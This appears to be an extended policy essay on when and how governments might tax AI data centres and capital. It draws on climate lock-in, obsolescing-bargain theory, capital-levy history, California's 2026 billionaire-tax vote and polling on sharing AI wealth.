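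Letting a company deduct the full cost of its chips in the first year delays its tax more than it reduces it. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and pays tax at 21 per cent saves $21 billion in the first year if it deducts the whole cost at once. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $4.2 billion a year, which adds up to the same $21 billion. As long as the company stays profitable, the government loses the interest on the tax it collects later.

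While investment is growing quickly, immediate deductions are larger than deductions spread over five years would be. If spending doubles every year, they are about 2.6 times as large. Once spending has stayed level for five years, the two methods give the same deduction each year, and tax receipts recover without any new law. The collapse in receipts during a building boom is therefore a poor guide to how much the existing tax could raise afterwards, and the government has not permanently lost all of that revenue.

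### What climate researchers count

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. In 2000 Gregory Unruh used the term carbon lock-in for the way fossil-fuel technology and the institutions around it keep each other in place. Later researchers found a way to measure the physical part of this lock-in. They add up the carbon dioxide that the world's existing power stations, factories and vehicles will release if they run for their normal lifetimes, and they call this committed emissions. For example, a coal-fired power station that emits 5 million tonnes a year and has 30 years left has committed 150 million tonnes.

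In *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) estimated that the energy infrastructure then in place would emit 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060. Their range was 282 to 701 billion tonnes, depending mainly on how long the infrastructure lasts. Warming would reach about 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels. They concluded that the sources of the most threatening emissions had not yet been built.

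By 2019, nine more years of construction had raised committed emissions above the limit for 1.5°C. Tong and colleagues' *Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure Jeopardize 1.5 °C Climate Target* put them at about 658 billion tonnes, compared with the 420 to 580 billion that would have kept an even or better chance of staying below that temperature. The estimate ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes because the lifetimes of infrastructure were uncertain.

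In *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), the US Council of Economic Advisers reviewed earlier modelling studies and found that each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching a given climate target by about 40 per cent on average, or about 3.4 per cent a year. The cost rises because the world then has to cut emissions faster and retire some plant early.

The same method of counting works for AI. A legislature can list existing data centres, estimate how long each will run and add up the tax that an exemption would forgo. But the 40 per cent figure does not apply to AI. A climate target allows a fixed quantity of carbon dioxide, so every tonne uses up part of it, however large the economy becomes. Governments that want to share the gains of AI care more about the proportion of those gains their tax reaches. An exemption worth $5 billion a year matters a good deal if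 the tax raises $10 billion, but very little if it raises $500 billion. Stopping a coal plant's emissions also means closing it or fitting new equipment, whereas a data centre can stay open and pay the tax. This comparison does not settle whether taxing plant already built does so little harm.

### If a new rule exempts existing data centres

Suppose AI data centres have 10 gigawatts of capacity and the total doubles every year. A government plans an annual charge on capacity but will exempt whatever is running when the rule takes effect. If the rule takes effect after one year, 20 gigawatts will be exempt. After two years it will be 40 gigawatts, and after three years 80.

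The longer a government waits, the more plant is exempt, but growth after the rule matters as much as growth before it. If capacity doubles every year, the exempt plant makes up one eighth of the total three years after the rule, whichever year the government chose. At $100 million per gigawatt a year, a government that waited one year would then forgo $2 billion a year on exempt plant and collect $14 billion on the rest. One that waited three years would forgo $8 billion and collect $56 billion, but it would reach that position two years later and would have collected nothing during the extra two years of waiting.

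The result depends on continued growth. The table compares the exempt share at the end of year six under three assumptions about what happens after year three.

| Years of waiting | Exempt capacity | Exempt share if capacity keeps doubling | Exempt share if companies add 40 gigawatts a year after year three | Exempt share if building stops after year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 gigawatts | 3% | 10% | 25% |
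| 2 | 40 gigawatts | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 80 gigawatts | 13% | 40% | 100% |

Each year of waiting doubles the exempt share in every column. If capacity keeps doubling, the last year of delay increases the share from 6 to 13 per cent, and a slightly higher rate on the remaining plant could make up the lost revenue. If building stops after year three, the same year of delay increases it from 50 to 100 per cent, so the tax raises no money.

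Growth rates vary greatly depending on what is measured. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites a doubling time of six months for the leading models. If installed computing power grew at that rate, the computing power that existed when a rule was introduced would make up only one sixty-fourth of the total three years later.

Electricity use grows much more slowly, partly because new chips do more computing with the same power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 in 2030, growth of roughly 15 per cent a year. For the specialised servers that mostly run AI, it projected growth of about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, plant in place when a rule was made would still account for 46 per cent of electricity use three years later. The projection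 predates the contracts of 2026 and may prove too low, but power demand would have to grow more than twice as fast to double every year.

There are also reasons to expect building to slow. The Economist article reports that investment in AI by the big technology companies will probably level off from 2028. Capacity would still grow, but by a similar amount each year, which is closer to the middle of the three growth assumptions. Local resistance could slow construction sooner. Resources, a magazine about energy and environmental policy, cites a report that opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of possible data-centre investment in the United States, and says more than a dozen states have considered pausing construction.

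The cutoff date a law uses to define "existing" capacity can matter as much as years of delay. Anthropic's leases that had not begun by June 2026 start between then and 2028, so a company may already have signed for two years' worth of future capacity when a law passes. In the example, a government that acts after one year but exempts everything under contract for the next two would exempt 80 gigawatts instead of 20, the same amount as if it had waited until year three. The law could avoid this by exempting only plant that was already operating when the legislature first published the proposal, which would also give companies less reason to rush to sign contracts before the vote.

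It also matters whether the law exempts the chips or the site. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, and Anthropic leases its Broadcom equipment for five years. Buildings, grid links and power stations last for decades. An exemption for the chips in use on a given day would mostly disappear within five or six years, while an exemption for the site would also cover each new set of chips. If every replacement did three times as much computing with the same electricity, an exempt site would do 27 times as much untaxed computing after three replacements. Pennsylvania's treatment of extra load would not apply to this growth, because the site would draw no more power.

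### Why spending is a poor measure

Reports about AI infrastructure usually give totals in dollars, but a rising total does not necessarily mean a rising cost of reform, and the totals are not always comparable with each other. Anthropic's reported commitments rose 74 per cent in six weeks, from $518 billion in late September to $900.9 billion in November. Some of the increase came from new contracts, but the September figure covered six partners under an earlier draft, and Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the later prospectus overlap.

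Even real growth in commitments can be a misleading measure of lock-in. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's binding purchase commitments grew almost fivefold, from $54.6 billion in December 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. But its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, so a token tax would have been easier for the company to bear in June than six months earlier. The ratio could rise again if revenue disappoints, because the payments are due regardless. A government worried about lock-in should therefore compare the payments AI companies cannot cancel with their revenue.

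The tax at stake is also smaller than the size of the contracts suggests. The Economist article estimates that Americans spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, against a wage bill of $16 trillion. If that spending did not fall, a 10 per cent tax on it would raise $70 billion a year, about as much as an extra 0.4 per cent tax on wages, and exempting half of it would lose $35 billion. If AI spending stays near its present size, a careless exemption loses a modest amount of revenue. If it grows enormously for many years, the exempt part becomes a small fraction of the total. Waiting costs the most if the boom lasts through the years of delay and ends soon after the law passes, because most of the data centres that AI will ever need would then be exempt.

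## Whether AI capital is easier to tax before or after it is built

Exempting existing data centres would spare the owners who are least able to escape a new tax. A company cannot move a finished building and its grid connection to another country, and it will keep the site running as long as that pays better than closing it. A government that waits may therefore be able to charge more than one that acts early. The size of this advantage depends on how many data centres companies have yet to build and how easily they could build them elsewhere.

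### What an owner will pay

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and earns $2 billion a year after running costs. Investors would not have built it unless they expected at least $1.5 billion a year. If it closed, the company could earn $0.6 billion a year by using the equipment elsewhere.

If a data centre would earn $2 billion a year before tax and investors need $1.5 billion a year to build it, a tax above $0.5 billion a year stops the project. Once it is built, the owner will keep it open as long as it earns more after tax than the $0.6 billion a year available from closing or moving it. The most the government can collect therefore rises to about $1.4 billion a year, nearly triple the earlier limit, because much of the cost of building the data centre is now sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover it.

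Of that $1.4 billion, $0.5 billion is economic rent. Economists call the other $0.9 billion a quasi-rent because investors would not have built without expecting it, but the owner does not need it to keep operating. Both kinds of rent look like high profit in a company's accounts.

The extra power to tax fades as the equipment wears out. Suppose $1 billion of the $1.5 billion pays for chips that last five years, and the rest pays for the building and the grid connection. When the chips wear out, the owner has to decide again whether to invest. If the building has no other use, the owner will buy new chips as long as the tax is no more than $1 billion a year. That limit is down from $1.4 billion, but it is still twice the highest tax at which an owner would build a new site.

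Before construction, a government may be unable to collect even the $0.5 billion. If a neighbouring state offers equally good conditions and no tax, the company will build there. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes site selection in the United States as an often secretive contest that sets states and localities against one another and weakens their bargaining position. A federal tax would end the contest between states, but not the one between countries.

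### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described this shift of power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, and called it the obsolescing bargain. A company starts with the upper hand because it can invest in several countries and has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money, the government can use the investment as leverage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business, and high profits sent abroad make the original terms look like a mistake. The government then raises taxes or takes over the company.

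Vernon's model fitted the wave of nationalisations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the studies that tested the model and concludes that it did much worse elsewhere. In manufacturing, and especially in high technology, companies mostly kept the terms they had won. The Mexican government had the most bargaining power over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter the market. The carmakers grew stronger afterwards as they built ties with local suppliers and promised more technology. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies defeated it by moving their rigs out, cancelling new investments and getting the American government to intervene on their behalf.

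Eden and colleagues explain these results by what the government still wants from the company. A state that depends on continuing investment and new technology cannot freely take more from investments already made. An AI data centre is fixed in place like a mine, but its chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that seized one from a foreign company would soon need somebody to sell it new chips. The United States is better placed than most countries because its leading AI companies are American and have no foreign government to call on for help.

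### The cost of taking the most

Suppose a country has ten of these data centres, and companies plan to double the number every year. An annual tax of $1.4 billion on each would raise $14 billion a year but stop companies from building more there. An annual tax of $0.5 billion on each would let building continue, raising $5 billion in the first year, $10 billion in the second, $20 billion in the third and $40 billion in the fourth. Over the four years, the lower tax would raise $75 billion and the higher one $56 billion. The higher tax would also leave the country with ten data centres instead of eighty.

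If companies had already stopped building, the lower tax would raise only $20 billion over the same four years, while the higher one would still raise $56 billion. So a heavy tax on existing plant pays best when the boom is ending, which is also when exempting that plant would lose the most revenue.

In theory a government could charge the ten old sites $1.4 billion each and promise that every new site will pay only $0.5 billion. But a year later the ten new sites would be sunk capital too, and breaking the promise would raise another $9 billion a year. Investors can work this out before they build. This problem is called time inconsistency, and it arises when a government that promises low taxes to attract investment gains by breaking the promise once the investment is made.

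### The middle of history

The law article *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) describes a conflict between two well-known results. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under standard assumptions, a government choosing its taxes for all time before anyone has saved anything should tax wages and leave savings alone. Hemel calls this point the beginning of history. At the end of history, everybody has finished saving. Stanley Fischer's 1980 analysis implies that a government should then take all the capital and share it out, because no tax can change how much people have already saved. People who foresee this, however, will save nothing.

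Real governments fall between the two cases, because wealth is already unequal and people still have investment decisions to make. The two results don't determine the right tax rate for these governments, which depends on how far investors believe a government's promises.

Hemel argues that good tax administration can make a government's promises not to impose a sudden levy on capital less believable. A government that knows who owns what and has an office able to collect can easily carry out such a levy, so owners have more reason to fear one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build the administration for taxing capital early, since companies may see the preparation as a threat.

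Low taxes can also deter investors. If inequality keeps growing, owners may decide that the low rate cannot last and expect a drastic levy later. Suppose the investors in the example see a 60 per cent chance that a government will impose the full $1.4 billion tax once they have built. The expected tax of $0.84 billion is too high for them to build, although they would have built under a guaranteed tax of $0.4 billion. In that case, a moderate tax now could increase investment. There is little sign that AI investors are this worried yet, since companies signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 while politicians openly discussed public stakes.

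Governments have looked for ways to bind themselves. Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, find that a policy of no capital levies fails if later policymakers are unconstrained, but holds if each of them inherits a strict enough commitment to protect existing wealth. Treaties can provide such a commitment. According to *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, an investment treaty that stops a host country from changing the terms can solve the problem for the investor. But if a few poor countries sign such treaties, they can push all the others into signing, which leaves all of them worse off. The same could happen to countries competing for data centres.

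Voters may be a better guarantee against a levy on capital. *Capital Taxation under Political Constraints* (Scheuer and Wolitzky 2016) models a tax policy that lasts only if too few citizens will want to overturn it later. The best policy in the model taxes the savings of the rich and subsidises saving by poorer or middle-class people. People who own capital have a reason to oppose a levy on it, which is an argument for universal basic capital however much it pays out.

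### Taxing existing wealth without a levy

Korinek and Lockwood reach Fischer's conclusion with their own argument. In theory, a surprise tax on capital people already hold is better than a continuing tax on its normal return, because it comes too late to discourage saving. But they leave it out of their practical recommendations, because governments would be tempted to repeat it and owners could reasonably call it expropriation.

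A consumption tax reaches much of the same wealth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages and a one-time tax on initial capital, both at a rate of t/(1+t). Under a 25 per cent consumption tax, a fortune of $125 million buys $100 million of goods, just as it would after a 20 per cent levy. Owners pay the tax when they spend, wherever the data centre stands. They avoid it if they never spend the money or if they move abroad to do so.

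Many countries have introduced value-added taxes, a form of consumption tax, without causing a panic about further levies. Hemel suggests that this is because the records needed for the tax are of little use for seizing assets, and because the revenue reduces the need to seize them. People also do not think of a value-added tax as a levy on wealth.

The other solution Korinek and Lockwood favour is public shareholdings. The state buys shares with tax revenue and receives the same return as any other shareholder. If it puts up $1 billion of the $10 billion for the data centre, it gets $0.2 billion a year, and the private investors still get $1.8 billion on their $9 billion, so nobody has a reason to invest less. The state's income rises and falls with the company's profits without any change in the law, so the state can collect more as profits grow without breaking a promise.

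The argument works only for shares that the state buys. If the government takes a tenth of an existing company without paying, that is a capital levy, and investors will fear another. Once the data centre is running, investors who require 15 per cent a year will value it at about $13.3 billion, so a tenth costs the state $1.33 billion and earns it the same 15 per cent as other investors. Buying the shares therefore gives the public the insurance they provide but transfers no wealth from the owners, and the money for them has to come from other taxes.

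A cash-flow tax has nearly the same effect as a state shareholding. The company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, deducts no interest, and pays tax on everything it earns afterwards. At 30 per cent, the state bears $3 billion of the data centre's $10 billion cost and collects $0.6 billion of the $2 billion it earns each year. Investors put in $7 billion and keep $1.4 billion a year, a return of 20 per cent, the same as they would have earned untaxed. The tax takes only rent, provided that the state also pays its share when a project fails.

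The tax rate at the time of construction therefore matters. American companies now deduct the full cost of most equipment at a 21 per cent rate. If the whole $10 billion qualified and Congress later raised the rate to 40 per cent, the investors would have put in $7.9 billion after tax and would keep $1.2 billion a year, about the 15 per cent return they required. A rate above 40 per cent would start to take the quasi-rent. A later rise in an ordinary profits tax is therefore partly a levy on existing capital.

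### Levies that governments have tried

An open levy can work under narrow conditions. Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that a levy need not reduce later saving and investment if it responds to an event that everyone had anticipated as possible, that outsiders can verify and that the government does not control. A war debt might qualify, as might a fall in wages' share of output if an independent statistics office measured it and the law had set the threshold in advance.

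Eichengreen finds that in practice democratic debate delays the levy, owners use the time to move their money, and the emergency that justified the levy recedes. The exception is Japan, where the government imposed a levy with a top rate of 90 per cent in 1946 and 1947, and rapid growth followed. But Japan was under Allied occupation, which suppressed parts of the democratic process and allowed later governments to disclaim responsibility for the levy.

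California tested the idea in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5 per cent of their wealth, excluding property and some retirement assets. To stop people from leaving during the campaign, it applied to anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. But a Stanford University study cited by CBS News estimated that billionaires who had already left took about $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. The study estimated the likely revenue at about $30 billion, against the $100 billion that supporters promised. Those departures explain less than half of the gap.

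Supporters, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, replied that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. Both observations can be true, because a billionaire can change address without moving a company. An owner who leaves the state may avoid a tax based on residence, but the state could still tax data centres located there.

California voters rejected the billionaire tax by about 52 to 48 per cent. They also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* reports that the measure also bars most retroactive taxes on earnings, except to pay for emergencies such as fires and floods. California has thus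 given investors something close to the commitment economists describe, just as its AI fortunes are growing fastest. The commitment is weak, since the tax's supporters already talk of trying again in 2028.

A small tax on data centres depends less on investors' trust. *Data centers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, proposes that Virginia charge an emergency tax of 1 per cent on existing and future data-centre investment for two years, renewable until 2035. The tax would have raised $330 million on the $33 billion of investment that used the state's sales tax exemption in 2025, while the exemption saved the owners $1.9 billion. Investors would probably treat an emergency tax that a state can renew four times as permanent. But the tax on the $10 billion data centre would be $100 million a year, and the project would still go ahead.

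### How fast capital can leave

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that AI will make it easier for capital to escape taxation. Few owners will ship a data centre abroad, but they can make new investments there. Today a shortage of skilled workers limits where companies can build factories, and robots would remove that limit. New technology might also allow companies to run facilities in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them.

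In one thought experiment, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. The estimated time until the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one is around a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year, and one year at 100 per cent.

How quickly capital in the low-tax country doubles depends on which money the investor puts there. If the investor reinvests only the profits earned in that country, its capital doubles when (1 + r)^t = 2, where r is the yearly return and t is the number of years. It doubles sooner if the investor also sends over profits from the high-tax country, and much sooner if the equipment wears out quickly, because the investor can then replace old equipment in the low-tax country instead of the high-tax one.

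| Yearly return | Yearly loss of equipment's value | Money sent to the low-tax country | Time until it has twice as much capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Its own profits | 14.2 years |
| 5% | None | Profits from both countries | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 30% | Profits from both, and all replacement spending | 1 year |
| 100% | None | Its own profits | 1 year |
| 100% | None | Profits from both countries | 7 months |

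The 30 per cent figure comes from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026). Albrecht thinks it is plausible for the most advanced AI hardware, mainly because each new generation makes the last one worth less. In the third row, the high-tax country's capital falls from 100 to 70 within a year, while the other country's rises from 100 to 140. This could happen without explosive growth, because short-lived chips are enough and companies already use them.

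If a government taxes the existing plant heavily, its revenue from the tax then falls by 30 per cent a year, and the tax raises about 3.3 times its first-year revenue in total. At present the move abroad would be slower than this, because a company also needs power and a grid connection in the new country, and those can take years to arrange.

### Who pays if capital can leave

Albrecht accepts that capital is mobile but, unlike Trammell and Patel, argues against a steep worldwide tax on it. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on capital income means a project must earn 10 per cent before tax. Companies stop building whatever earns less. Workers then have less equipment to work with and their wages fall, while the owners of capital still get their 5 per cent. In this model, the wages lost in the long run are at least as large as the revenue raised. Making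 the tax worldwide does not prevent this, because people can still spend their money instead of saving it.

This is a strong objection to a permanent tax on the normal return, but it does not apply to every tax on AI capital. It holds in the long run, after owners have had time to adjust. In the first years, owners bear the tax on plant they have already built. The objection also does not apply to a tax on rent. An owner who earns $2 billion from a project that needed to earn $1.5 billion to be worth building can pay $0.4 billion in tax and still go ahead. The objection is also weaker when wages are a smaller part of people's income, the case Trammell and Patel consider.

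Whether a country can tax the rent depends on where the rent comes from. If the $0.5 billion comes from cheap power and a scarce grid connection, the company cannot take it abroad, and the government can tax it before or after construction. If it comes from a better AI model, the company can earn it from a data centre almost anywhere, and a tax on the site will lead the company to build its next one elsewhere. That rent is easier to capture through the company's worldwide profits or its shares.

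In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Trammell and Patel overstate the problem of capital flight. Governments already use capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, and powerful countries can force weaker ones to cooperate. He therefore thinks the major powers could enforce a capital tax if they wanted to. He still expects a wealth tax in a single US state such as California to drive out the people it targets, and considers taxes on high incomes and realised gains much safer.

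An agreement between large economies to tax AI capital may be harder to enforce later than now, even if each of them could still tax the data centres within its own borders. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, so larger countries can punish them at little cost to themselves. Trammell and Patel point out that once machines do the work, a country that attracts enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

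## Whether the public's bargaining power falls as AI improves

A government can tax data centres or take shares in AI companies later only if a legislature will still pass the law. Many people who favour early action doubt that it will. They think employers and politicians listen to ordinary people because the economy needs their work, the state needs their taxes and parties need their votes, and they expect AI to reduce the need for the work and the taxes. Their critics answer that votes are enough to preserve the public's influence.

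### How ordinary people might lose their leverage

Sterri applies the argument to employers, who stop fearing strikes once machines can do the work. Huang and Manning extend it to the state. They argue that governments answer to citizens partly because citizens' work funds them, and that if a government instead got its revenue from AI and handed out benefits, its citizens would become dependent clients. A universal basic income would not solve the problem, because people without bargaining power could not stop a later government from cutting it.

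The state might also invest less in people. Schools, clinics and honest courts make workers more productive, so a government that taxes wages earns back part of what it spends on them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government funded by AI companies would lose this reason to invest, much as some oil states neglect their people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

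Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes. Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival, and Oman's sultan had come to power during an armed rebellion. People whose work a state does not need can still have leverage if the ruler fears them.

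Carvalho adds that owners would gain power. If a few companies supply the AI that whole industries run on, they could cut off a country that opposed them, in effect a strike by owners. That threat depends on competitors being unable to catch up. Carvalho also expects that once machines have replaced workers, elites will unwind reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a universal income. Elites could do this even if many companies sold equally good AI.

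The public could lose bargaining power without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. As AI replaces employees, officials and soldiers, each of these systems can drift away from what people want, and drift in one can speed up drift in the others, for example when companies use new wealth to shape the law. If they are right, there may be no single moment of breakdown, which is a problem for anyone who expects a crisis to produce redistributive laws, as the Depression produced the New Deal.

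### Programmes that create their own defenders

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained why the order of events matters so much. Pierson calls politics path dependent when each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because people adapt to what exists and switching becomes harder. An urn holding one red ball and one black ball illustrates this. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls are then red, and the chance of drawing red next rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the urn already holds fifty of each colour, drawing a red ball raises the chance only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

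Public programmes behave like this because they create beneficiaries. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social spending much less than they had hoped, largely because the people who relied on it defended it. Unions were losing power in both countries at the time, so the programmes they had helped to win outlasted much of their strength. This is the best reason to build institutions early if the public's leverage is going to fall, since a programme that people win while they can still strike may survive the loss of that power.

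Private owners benefit in the same way. Companies defend their existing tax exemptions, and owners of financial assets in California now benefit from the ban in Proposition 42. A badly designed public programme would also gain defenders, which is what Leicht and Ball fear. Path dependence therefore makes both waiting and an early mistake more harmful.

People who receive a benefit do not always manage to keep it. In the second half of 2021 the American government sent about 35 million families up to $300 a month for each child, but Congress had approved the larger benefit for one year and let it lapse. A small public fund might have even fewer defenders. Five per cent of OpenAI, at its asking price of $1.25 trillion, is worth $62.5 billion, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent of that every year would give each American about $7 a year. A windfall clause would have no beneficiaries to defend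 it until the windfall arrived.

### Why sharing might become easier

Trammell and Patel accept that the rich may bend policy in their favour and that a government with a robotic army could put down a revolt more easily. But they think a shift from wages to capital income makes redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. People also regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

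The point about effort is weaker than it looks, because AI would remove one reason to tax the rich lightly but add another. Trammell and Patel explain later in the same essay that when machines can build more machines, the growth of the economy depends on how much people save. A tax that discourages saving then lowers the growth rate, so it does more damage than a capital tax does today.

Anyone who expects voters to gladly tax capital also has to explain why they don't tax it more already. Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of Americans held no shares in 2022, and that ownership among the rest was extremely unequal. Before counting any effect on investment, most people would gain from a tax on shares if the revenue were divided equally among everyone, yet the United States has no such tax. In November 2026 Californians rejected the tax on billionaires' wealth and, on the same day,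 extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington upheld a tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, according to WFTV. Income taxes usually cover dividends and realised gains as well as pay, so voters may object less to taxing the rich than to taxing the assets the rich own.

Trammell and Ho (2026) address the loss of leverage more directly in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They point out that nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Rich taxpayers keep paying because other rich taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. They see no fundamental reason why this could not continue, though they understand why people would like a firmer guarantee than the good behaviour of the wealthy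 towards one another.

Pensions show that people can keep a claim on the state after they stop working. But pensioners worked earlier in life, and today's workers vote for pensions because they expect to need them. No modern democracy has had a majority of adults who depended permanently on owners with no use for their labour. That majority would have far more votes than pensioners do, so its position could be better or worse than theirs, and we can't tell which from the existing welfare state.

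Trammell and Patel also argue that power can come from being able to destroy production, which people might keep after they are no longer necessary for it. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people once got from their jobs and now have to get at a gym. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version, in which each citizen owns some productive machinery and can switch it off, so that people could halt production as strikers do. A law creating this system would have to pass while ordinary people still had the influence to demand it. If this is how the public keeps its leverage, governments have to protect its political power early, even if the payments can come later.

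### What happened from 2020 to 2026

Interest in sharing AI wealth has grown. Andrew Yang, who had proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month because of automation, left the Democratic presidential race in February 2020 after the first two contests. A year later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value into a public fund each year, in shares. By June 2026 OpenAI was promoting a "Public Wealth Fund" of donated shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taking 50 per cent of AI companies' stock by law (Fortune, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, 2026). Donald Trump said that month that he believed the companies would share their wealth voluntarily (Miller, *Trump Proposes Public Wealth Fund with AI Companies*, 2026). *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on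 billionaires*, by Dolan and Iyer, reports that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, opposed his state's billionaire tax and proposed a national one instead.

The voluntary offers are small. Industry sources told Fortune that the donated stake might be between 1 and 5 per cent. Altman's 2021 plan would have reached 5 per cent in two years and continued to rise. That plan was a tax on every large company, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the amount on offer has not grown with the companies' value.

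The Trump administration has taken public stakes in companies without waiting for a new institution. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) describes deals with more than two dozen companies, including one for a 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel, that the government made with little public debate. This shows that an American government can become a large shareholder quickly. But citizens receive nothing from the shares until somebody decides how to distribute the money, and Fortune reports that the government would probably need either approval from Congress or a government-affiliated body to hold shares in AI companies.

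Political spending by the AI industry rose from almost nothing over the same years. The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and has money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two fought about regulation, so these sums are weak evidence of what the industry would spend to stop a tax.

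The money had limited effect. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law, in a congressional primary, but he lost to a campaign that Leading the Future had helped with $8 million. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats. Sledge found that, as the public turned against AI, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, who could put pressure on him partly because the company still needs them.

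Owners spend much more when a tax is aimed at them. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's Proposition 40, while its supporters raised $33.5 million (Jefferson Public Radio, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Including the campaigns for two rival measures, the total was more than $500 million (Los Angeles Times, *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election*, 2026).

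The billionaires spent less than 0.4 per cent of the $100 billion that sponsors expected the California tax to raise. At that rate, Anthropic's owners would spend about $3.3 billion to stop a law that took half of the company at its first-day closing value, about 28 times what both AI networks spent in 2026. They might spend less, because it is harder to get many thousands of shareholders to contribute than the roughly 250 people who would have owed the California tax.

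Proposition 40 came close to passing, with 47.2 per cent of the vote, although its opponents had eleven times as much money and the support of a Democratic governor. But the attempt also provoked Proposition 42, which makes another attempt harder.

A campaign deciding when to act should account for the risk that a failed attempt will make later success less likely. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of passing a law if it waits five years, but if it tries now and fails, its opponents will win a ban that halves that chance to 15 per cent. Trying now then improves the overall chance only if the first attempt has more than about an 18 per cent chance of success. If the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance, trying now lowers the overall chance from 30 per cent to about 24 per cent.

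### What the polls measure

Polls in 2026 found majority support for several ways of sharing AI's gains. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, published its figures in July.

| Proposal | Support | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Move 50 per cent of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | Verasight |
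| The same proposal, with Sanders named as its author | 64% | Verasight |
| Tax AI companies to pay for retraining displaced workers | 74% | Data for Progress |
| Tax AI companies to expand unemployment insurance | 70% | Data for Progress |
| Tax AI companies to pay for a universal basic income | 59% | Data for Progress |

A campaign would erode some of this support. Verasight found that Republican support for the stock transfer fell from 59 to 48 per cent when the question named Sanders. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of Democrats but 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

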